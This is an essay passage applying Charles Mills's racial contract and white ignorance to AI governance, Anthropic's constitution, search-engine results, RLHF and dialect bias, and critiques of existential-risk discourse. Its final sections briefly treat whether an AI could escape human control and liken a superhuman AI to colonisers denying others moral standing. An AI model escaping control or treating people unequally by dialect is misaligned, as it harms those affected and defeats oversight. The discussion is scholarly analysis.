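The New Deal is also a better historical example for Tiwari and Siddiqui than anything in their article. As part of this new social contract, the Social Security Act of 1935 created pensions but excluded farm and domestic workers, and therefore most black workers. The act had no racial wording, and historians dispute whether Congress made the exclusion for racial reasons.

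None of this shows that OpenAI's fund would repeat the exclusion. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its proposals as a starting point, invites others to challenge them or choose among them through the democratic process, and reports more than 400 responses. OpenAI also offers grants of up to $100,000 for research on these and related ideas. Even so, the company chose the opening terms and decides whose research it funds.

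### Five theorists on the legitimacy of AI

In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) use contract theory as a standard for judging how governments and companies govern with AI. They compare Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and the libertarian Robert Nozick on three kinds of legitimacy: whether those in power follow proper procedures, whether they meet moral standards such as fairness, and whether the people they govern recognise their authority. They also distinguish hypothetical consent from explicit consent, which is a deliberate agreement, and from tacit consent, which people give through conduct such as using public services.

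They find that current AI governance fails to meet the standards of every theory, though for different reasons, and that each theory also fails to account for some aspect of AI. Their hybrid model takes one requirement from each theorist.

| Theorist | Main source of consent | Difficulty with AI | Requirement in the hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | A founding agreement, then obedience | His test is order, which overlooks harms that are neither violent nor visible | A named authority that is legally accountable for each public system |
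| Locke | Joining a society, or using its benefits while free to leave | People cannot leave when public services depend on AI | Reversible decisions where rights are at stake |
| Rousseau | Taking part in making the laws | The rules are in code that citizens neither see nor write | Citizens' assemblies and public workshops on design |
| Rawls | Hypothetical choice behind a veil of ignorance | He assumes shared information, but AI systems are opaque | Tests for unequal effects, and corrections |
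| Nozick | Actual voluntary agreements | He overlooks private power over jobs or credit that violates no property right | Practical alternatives to dealing with an AI system |

Many of these requirements are sensible, but the theories behind them conflict. Nozick rejected both hypothetical consent and the idea that justice requires a particular distribution, so he would object to correcting a system's outputs until they met Rawls's standard. The model also weakens consent where people cannot opt out. For example, Chung and Schiff suggest that citizens could review and challenge new rules for an automated tax system before the rules take effect. That would be useful, but it would let citizens object to the rules without giving them the power to refuse them.

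Another of their examples, software that screens immigrants, raises a problem closer to Mills's. The applicants are not citizens, so they would have no seat in a citizens' assembly that reviewed the software. Mills's definition of the racial contract explicitly covers people who deal with a white-ruled state as foreigners. Chung and Schiff propose international ethics councils but do not say whether applicants would sit on them.

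Chung and Schiff cite *The Racial Contract* four times, and the book supports some of these citations better than others. They are right to cite it as a critique of the social contract that might reveal limits in their five theories. They also cite it for the claim that Rawls's idealisation risks ignoring entrenched "social and technological inequalities". Mills complains in the book that political philosophers ignore basic political realities, but he does not discuss technological inequality. They cite it a third time for the claim that opaque algorithms can perpetuate disadvantage. The book is good evidence that disadvantage can persist under formally equal rules, but it does not discuss algorithms.

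The remaining citation is the least apt. Chung and Schiff cite *The Racial Contract* where they argue that AI's hidden workings and unequal access to information strain Rawls's assumptions. In their account, the people whom an AI system disadvantages cannot see how it works, whereas in Mills's account of white ignorance, it is the people who benefit who fail to understand. Publishing how a system works helps people who lack information, but it does little about people who have the information and do not want to believe it.

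Chung and Schiff say that universal principles can mask exclusion and that critical traditions should inform their model, but they leave most of that work, including postcolonial analysis, to future research.

### Missing consent and exclusion by group

An obvious objection to these complaints is that no product or law has everyone's consent. Drivers do not each approve the speed limit, and car makers do not poll pedestrians. If the lack of universal consent made AI illegitimate, almost everything else governments and companies do would be illegitimate too.

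The objection succeeds against anyone who argues from missing consent alone, but Mills's argument also requires that one group have lower moral standing, that weaker rules protect it, and that the group imposing those rules benefit. A speed limit that binds everyone equally meets none of these conditions, even if many drivers dislike it. The earlier example of driverless cars meets all three if the negotiators give less weight to black pedestrians' deaths in order to benefit white passengers.

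A system can have a great deal of consent and still exclude people. In the Geneva interview that Digital Watch transcribed, Thompson asked how AI could make government "more Athenian". Athenian citizens voted on laws in person, which is about as explicit as consent can be, but women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote.

A similar problem arises when people treat public acceptance of AI as a social contract. Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020), in *The Social Contract for AI*, hold that such a contract exists once there is "sufficient consensus within society" to adopt the technology. This standard is more realistic than universal consent. But if 90 per cent of a city's residents approve of face recognition by the police, and the police use it almost entirely in the neighbourhoods of the other 10 per cent, most of the people in the consensus have accepted a risk that falls on others.

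Pateman's worry about domination through agreement also remains. Even someone who belongs to no excluded race may have had no acceptable alternative when they formally consented to a company's terms because their employer required the software.

### Who wrote Claude's constitution?

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It explains how the models should behave and why, and the company uses it in training them. Mills died in 2021 and did not write about such documents, but one can ask his questions about this one. Anthropic's staff wrote it, with the philosopher Amanda Askell as the main author, and the company sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Most of Claude's users had no say in it, and neither did many people who never use Claude but are still affected, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer asks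 Claude to assess.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix 2026) offers a way to describe the applicant's position. In economics, a "principal" is someone who delegates a task to an agent. LaCroix counts as possible principals both the companies and users who direct an AI system and the people it affects, and points out that the system can serve some of them at the expense of others. Anthropic's constitution uses the word more narrowly, to mean only Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Claude gives weight to these principals' instructions. It should also consider other people's interests, but without acting on their behalf.

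The applicant therefore resembles what Mills called an object of the agreement. But each party in a lawsuit has a similar relation to the other side's lawyer, and that alone does not make anyone a subperson. The constitution also lists equal and fair treatment of all individuals among the values Claude should weigh, so its wording gives no race a lower standing. Anthropic lacks the consent of most people Claude affects. To show exclusion by group as well, a critic would need evidence of how Claude behaves, because a racial contract can operate even when the wording is egalitarian. Evidence that Claude rated the same CV lower under a name common among black Americans would be relevant.

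In 2023 Anthropic ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers chose them to be representative by age, gender, income and geography. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution, which overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written. It put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

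Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including race and disability. This is evidence, though from a single comparison, that public participation can change how a model treats people. Anthropic later drew on this research to add a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

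The participants all lived in the United States, while people use Claude in many countries. Even a representative sample would give small minorities little influence. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would have about ten members in a sample of 1,000. The organisers would have consulted those ten people, but they could not have secured a rule that most of the others opposed, because the organisers selected statements with wide support. Anthropic could give such groups a veto over rules that mainly affect them, but it would have to decide which groups qualify.

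## Whose knowledge and whose humanity AI systems and AI risk debates assume

An agreement about AI depends on both who the parties are and what they believe. Negotiators who think past discrimination no longer matters will see no reason to correct for it, even if every group is represented. In 1997 Mills argued that the racial contract requires such false beliefs, and he later developed this epistemology of ignorance into a theory of "white ignorance".

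### What counts as white ignorance

Mills (2007), in *White Ignorance*, addressed philosophers who study how social practices spread knowledge and error. He counted both false belief and the absence of true belief as ignorance. He called ignorance "white" only when white racism or white domination had helped to produce it. White people's ignorance of the exact temperature deep in the earth's crust does not qualify, because race has nothing to do with it.

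Bayruns García, in *Charles Mills’ Epistemology and Its Importance for and Social Science*, reads this as a counterfactual test of whether people would have been more likely to get a matter right without white domination. The matter need not concern race. His example is the scholars who assumed that the Aztecs wrote only in pictures, when they also had signs for syllables. He blames white supremacy for the mistake.

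MIT OpenCourseWare's *Charles Mills*, a philosophy course handout, summarises ten clarifications Mills made to his concept of white ignorance. Several concern who can have it. A racist can, but so can an unprejudiced person who overestimates the opportunities black Americans had after slavery because others suppressed the evidence. Black people can too, if they absorb the dominant picture. White people have it to different degrees, and some work to overcome it. Mills also recognised other kinds of group ignorance, such as male ignorance.

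In an interview with The Philosopher, Mills defined white ignorance more strictly, as ignorance that also "contributes to reproducing" white domination. The mistake about Aztec writing may meet the causal test, but someone would still have to show that it helps keep white people dominant.

The causal test improves on the 1997 version, in which Mills came close to treating disagreement as a sign of ignorance, because a critic now has to show what caused a particular error. This is often hard, and Mills accepted that some cases would be difficult to decide.

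### Does the concept treat white people as one block?

In *Hierarchies of White Advantage and Reciprist Epistemology*, the sociologist Linsey McGoey draws on 65 interviews with American voters. One of them, a 74-year-old bartender and cleaner in Florida whom she calls Donna Mae, is the daughter of a Ku Klux Klan member and tries to rid herself of any bigotry she has left. McGoey compares her with Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary during the invasion of Iraq. Mills wrote that whites in general cannot understand the world they have made, but Donna Mae had far less to do with making it than Rumsfeld did.

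McGoey also objects that the concept does not help to explain domination by people who are not white, such as Hindu nationalism in India. She argues that it flatters white people too, because commentators who use it tend to assume that white voters knew what they were doing while nonwhite voters who made the same choice were deluded. After the Brexit referendum, she says, critics mocked a white fish exporter who regretted voting to leave the European Union, and paid little attention to the nearly 40 per cent of British Indians who had voted the same way.

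McGoey criticises a 2021 article by Trip Glazer and Nabina Liebow. They cite a survey in which white Americans thought that the average black family had 80 per cent of the wealth of the average white family, when the real figure was 7 per cent, and they call this white ignorance. McGoey replies that Mills had excluded ignorance of the income distribution from white ignorance, but he meant the precise distribution of income, which is a different matter from the wealth gap between races. She also argues that black Americans misjudge economic mobility too, but black people can have white ignorance, so an error that both groups make may still have a racial cause. For the same reason, however, a survey of who makes the error cannot establish that cause. Glazer and Liebow would need evidence of how the error spread, for example through what schools teach about slavery and segregation.

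The best answer to McGoey's main objection is that white ignorance describes how a society produces beliefs, not a trait that white people share. Bain (2023), in *Mills's account of white ignorance*, defends a structural reading of this kind. On this reading, Donna Mae and Rumsfeld could hold the same false belief for the same reason while differing greatly in power and blame. Nikolaidis (2023), in *Structural white ignorance and education for racial justice*, adds that social structures often make white ignorance reasonable, so it is often unreasonable to hold individuals responsible for overcoming it. Anyone who accepts this has no reason to assume that white voters always know better. Mills can explain Hindu nationalism by another group's ignorance or by a caste contract.

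If, as this answer allows, some white people lack white ignorance and some black people have it, the name will keep misleading readers. McGoey concedes that Mills made the necessary qualifications and that the people who borrowed his term are more at fault.

### Search engines as classifiers

On the structural reading, the concept can also apply to software, which has no racial motives. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Noble drew on *The Racial Contract* to explain what Google showed people who searched for racial groups, although her approach owes more to Black feminist theory. In 2011 and 2012, searches for "Black girls" returned mostly pornography. Noble argues that Google's advertising business, not just the popularity of pornography, produced these results. In 2015, a search for "black on white crimes" returned white supremacist sites that disguised their purpose.

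The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argued in 2024 that such results belong to a social system of white ignorance. Some philosophers compare a search engine to a witness, who can mislead by saying something false. Habgood-Coote's argument depends on comparing it instead to a library catalogue, which sorts material by subject. If a library's shelf on Britain holds only books about England, the shelf misrepresents Britain even if every book is accurate and well written.

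This explains what was wrong with the results for "Black girls". Even if the pages contained no false statements, Google treated a search about Black girls as a request for pornography by ranking them first. The white supremacist pages, by contrast, were relevant to the search that returned them but false, and their high ranking made them look credible.

Habgood-Coote also considers the questions search engines suggest. In 2013 Noble typed "why are black people so" and Google suggested "loud", "athletic", "lazy" and "fast". These suggestions steer people's curiosity before they have read an answer. People can also remain ignorant because nobody around them thinks a question worth asking. Mills made a related point in 1997, when he asked why Locke never wrote a letter on the treatment of Native Americans, or Kant a defence of the personhood of black people.

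Habgood-Coote defines a racist technology using three conditions from the philosophers Liao and Huebner. The technology's bias must run in the same direction as an oppressive social system, that system must help cause the bias, and the technology must guide behaviour that sustains the system. The evidence is thinnest for the last condition. Noble discusses Dylann Roof, who murdered nine black churchgoers in 2015 and wrote that a search for "black on White crime" had led him to white supremacist material, but one man's account cannot show how search results affect millions of other people.

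If this argument is right, engineers can't solve the problem just by fixing each bad result as users report it, as they could if the results were random glitches. Google seems to have made fixes of this kind, because when Habgood-Coote repeated Noble's searches in 2022, the English results for "Black girls" were no longer mainly pornographic. But about half the first page for the French equivalent, "filles noires", was still pornographic. He therefore wants skilled human moderators who can recognise racial harms as they change, and he thinks the lasting remedy is political, because search engines will keep reproducing white ignorance for as long as it exists.

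His searches, like Noble's, are a small sample, and he acknowledges that a systematic study would be better. The most telling evidence comes from a comparison journalists made in 2020. Google's tool for advertisers suggested mostly pornographic keywords for "Black girls", "Asian girls" and "Latina girls", but blocked suggestions for "white girls". High demand for pornography does not explain why Google blocked suggestions for only one group. The comparison also suggests a more practical remedy than ending white ignorance, which is to require any protection for one group to cover the others, in every language the company serves.

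### From search results to language models

A chatbot resembles a witness more than a search engine does, because it composes an answer instead of listing pages. False statements therefore matter more, and users cannot look further down a list to see what the system left out. But a chatbot also classifies information. When someone asks for the main events of the nineteenth century, it must select which events count as main ones, and its answer can omit colonial rule even if every statement in it is true.

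Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, gives a reason to expect such omissions. He argues that machine learning systems are "epistemically conformist", meaning that they treat information as relevant only if it is statistically dominant. They therefore serve minorities badly, and he describes one of the resulting harms as a form of white ignorance. But some gaps in information have nothing to do with race. In one of his own examples, Google gives better results about the Beatles' "Hey Jude" than about a song by the Italian singer Paolo Conte. To meet Mills's test, a critic therefore has to show that racial domination made the information scarce, as when courts refused to hear the testimony of slaves.

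Miragoli's account also leaves out RLHF, which chatbot developers use to change how a model responds rather than simply accept whatever is most common in the training text. If RLHF removed racial bias, the argument from search engines would apply much less well to chatbots.

### What RLHF does to racial bias

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested this on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They measured bias before and after training Llama 3 with three methods of learning from preferences and Mistral with one, mainly on a dataset Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless.

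To measure covert bias, they gave a model tweets in African American English and in Standard American English, and asked it to describe the speaker. In one version of the test, each pair of tweets had the same meaning. For every trait, such as "brilliant", they compared how probable the model found the word after each tweet:

association score = average of log(probability after African American English ÷ probability after Standard American English)

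A score of zero means dialect makes no difference. If a model always gave "lazy" twice the probability after African American English, the score would be log 2, or about 0.69. To measure overt bias, the researchers named racial groups directly instead of using dialect.

Before preference training, Llama 3 associated very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. None of the three preference training methods changed this pattern much. The table gives the average shift in trait scores after training with one of them, direct preference optimisation. A positive number means traits moved towards African American English or, in the overt test, towards black people.

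| Model and training | Covert test, same meaning | Overt test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.175 | −0.365 |
| Llama 3, trained on example answers first | 0.053 | −0.032 |
| Llama 3, preference data in African American English only | 0.157 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3, half the data in African American English | 0.106 | −0.091 |
| Mistral | 0.044 | −0.116 |

These averages measure how far the scores moved, not whether the model became fairer, because scores for favourable and unfavourable traits can move together. Training the model on example answers first, which is common practice, made the scores harder to change. The researchers also used GPT-3.5 to translate 74,806 preference examples into African American English, but the overall pattern remained.

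Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had gone through far more training, came closest to treating African American English and Standard American English alike in the covert test. But it associated most traits, good and bad, with Standard American English, and Barnhart and colleagues interpret this as a new bias. In a separate test on occupations, almost every model linked African American English with less prestigious jobs when the tweets differed in meaning, though some of that difference may come from the tweets' subject matter.

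The study has clear limits. The models are small and several generations old, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters. They used tweets, which are unlike most requests to a chatbot, and measured the probabilities of words, not decisions about real people. They also had no dataset designed to remove dialect bias, so the results leave open whether preference training could remove it.

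### Raters, data and the racial contract

The covert bias existed before preference training began, so the raters did not create it. They were also badly placed to notice it, because they compare two answers to the same request and this bias appears only when someone compares answers to different speakers. Even a rater who rejects answers that insult black people cannot see that the model would have described the same person more kindly if they had used another dialect. Developers who want raters to catch this would have to show them how the model responds to the same content in different dialects.

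Recruiting different raters would not solve that problem, and raters' backgrounds do not determine whose values a model learns. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, note that companies routinely outsource RLHF to countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, and cite reports that some Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour for reviewing disturbing material. These workers may simply be applying the designers' judgement. A post on the forum LessWrong cites Mills to argue that the "human" in "human preferences" means a Western, affluent white man. The forum's moderators marked the post as insufficient in quality, and it offers no data on who the raters are.

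Zhang and Lu draw on the sociologist Aníbal Quijano's work on the legacy of colonialism, not on Mills. But their evidence about pay is closer to *The Racial Contract* than the evidence about dialect is, because Mills thought the contract's purpose was exploitation. Low pay does not prove a racial contract either, since companies also look for cheap labour where race plays no part.

Bias in a model is weak evidence of a racial contract. A model can pick up a prejudice from old text even though its developers dislike it and nobody profits from it. That prejudice may be a product of white ignorance, but a racial contract also needs a lower-ranked group and a beneficiary. Critics could look for much better evidence in how companies respond to faults. For example, a company might correct a fault that insulted white users within a week, but save money by taking a year to correct an equally serious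 one that insulted black users.

### Ali on existential risk

Existential risks from AI are risks that it will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. In a 2019 article, the computing scholar Syed Mustafa Ali suggested that talk of such risks helps white people stay dominant, though he allowed that it might be only a rhetorical strategy.

Ali's argument begins with "White Crisis", a recurring anxiety among white people when others challenge their dominance. He thinks that fears about the end of the world express this anxiety, and that "the world" is the racial order Europeans began to build in 1492. In his account, Europeans defined themselves as human by treating others as subhuman. Now that those others demand recognition as human, white people protect their position by moving up to the "transhuman", a human enhanced by technology. Meanwhile, a mostly white, male and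 Western group offers to save everyone from a danger that it arguably created. Ali describes White Crisis as a contributing factor, not the only cause.

*AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (Ali, 2024) proposes thinking of AI *as* white supremacy. It argues that whiteness, in the form of AI, is trying to occupy the place of God at the top of a hierarchy of beings.

Ali takes little of this from Mills. In 2024 he took his definition of white supremacy from *The Racial Contract*, where Mills calls it an unnamed political system that made the modern world, and he credited Mills with the view that liberalism is racialised. In 2019 he cited Mills alongside the theorist Sylvia Wynter on the origins of the category "human", a subject close to Mills's distinction between persons and subpersons. But White Crisis, the move to the transhuman and the place of God come from Ali himself or from other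 writers, and he does not use the idea of a contract to explain any of them.

Ali's argument cannot show that the risks are unreal. Whether an AI system could escape human control depends on what it can do, what it aims at and how well people can contain it, not on the race of the person giving the warning. Ali says the plausibility of apocalyptic AI should be judged through a political lens rather than a scientific one, but politics can only explain why people find a danger plausible.

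He also groups together people who want opposite things. Some transhumanists hope to merge with superhuman machines, while some of those who warn about existential risk want nobody to build such machines. The second group opposes the step by which, in Ali's account, whiteness would take the place of God. Concern about extinction is also hard to see as concern for white people only, since most of the people who would die are not white.

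Ali has a stronger case that a narrow group of researchers, in choosing which dangers to study, may overlook those that fall on others. The definition of existential risk can encourage this, because a disaster that killed 200 million people in poor countries would not count if civilisation recovered. That does not make the category racist, since there are good reasons to treat extinction as a special case. Supporting the charge would require evidence that researchers or funders give less weight to equally large and preventable harms when the victims are not white. Ali mostly offers evidence about who belongs to the group, such as a 2017 magazine feature on "Earth's Guardians" that pictured six white Europeans.

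Mills did not write about AI risk, but his work suggests a different criticism: researchers may be neglecting relevant history. People who fear superhuman AI fear that a more powerful group will take what it wants from a weaker one and deny it moral standing, and European colonialism is a well-documented case of this. Bayruns García cites estimates that the Spanish conquest of the Americas caused up to 100 million Indigenous deaths, and reports that few of his students, white or nonwhite, have any idea of the scale. Anyone who ignores this history when reasoning about how the powerful treat the weak leaves out some of the best evidence. The comparison is imperfect because colonisers usually needed the labour of the people they ruled, while an AI system that could do all human work would not need human labour.
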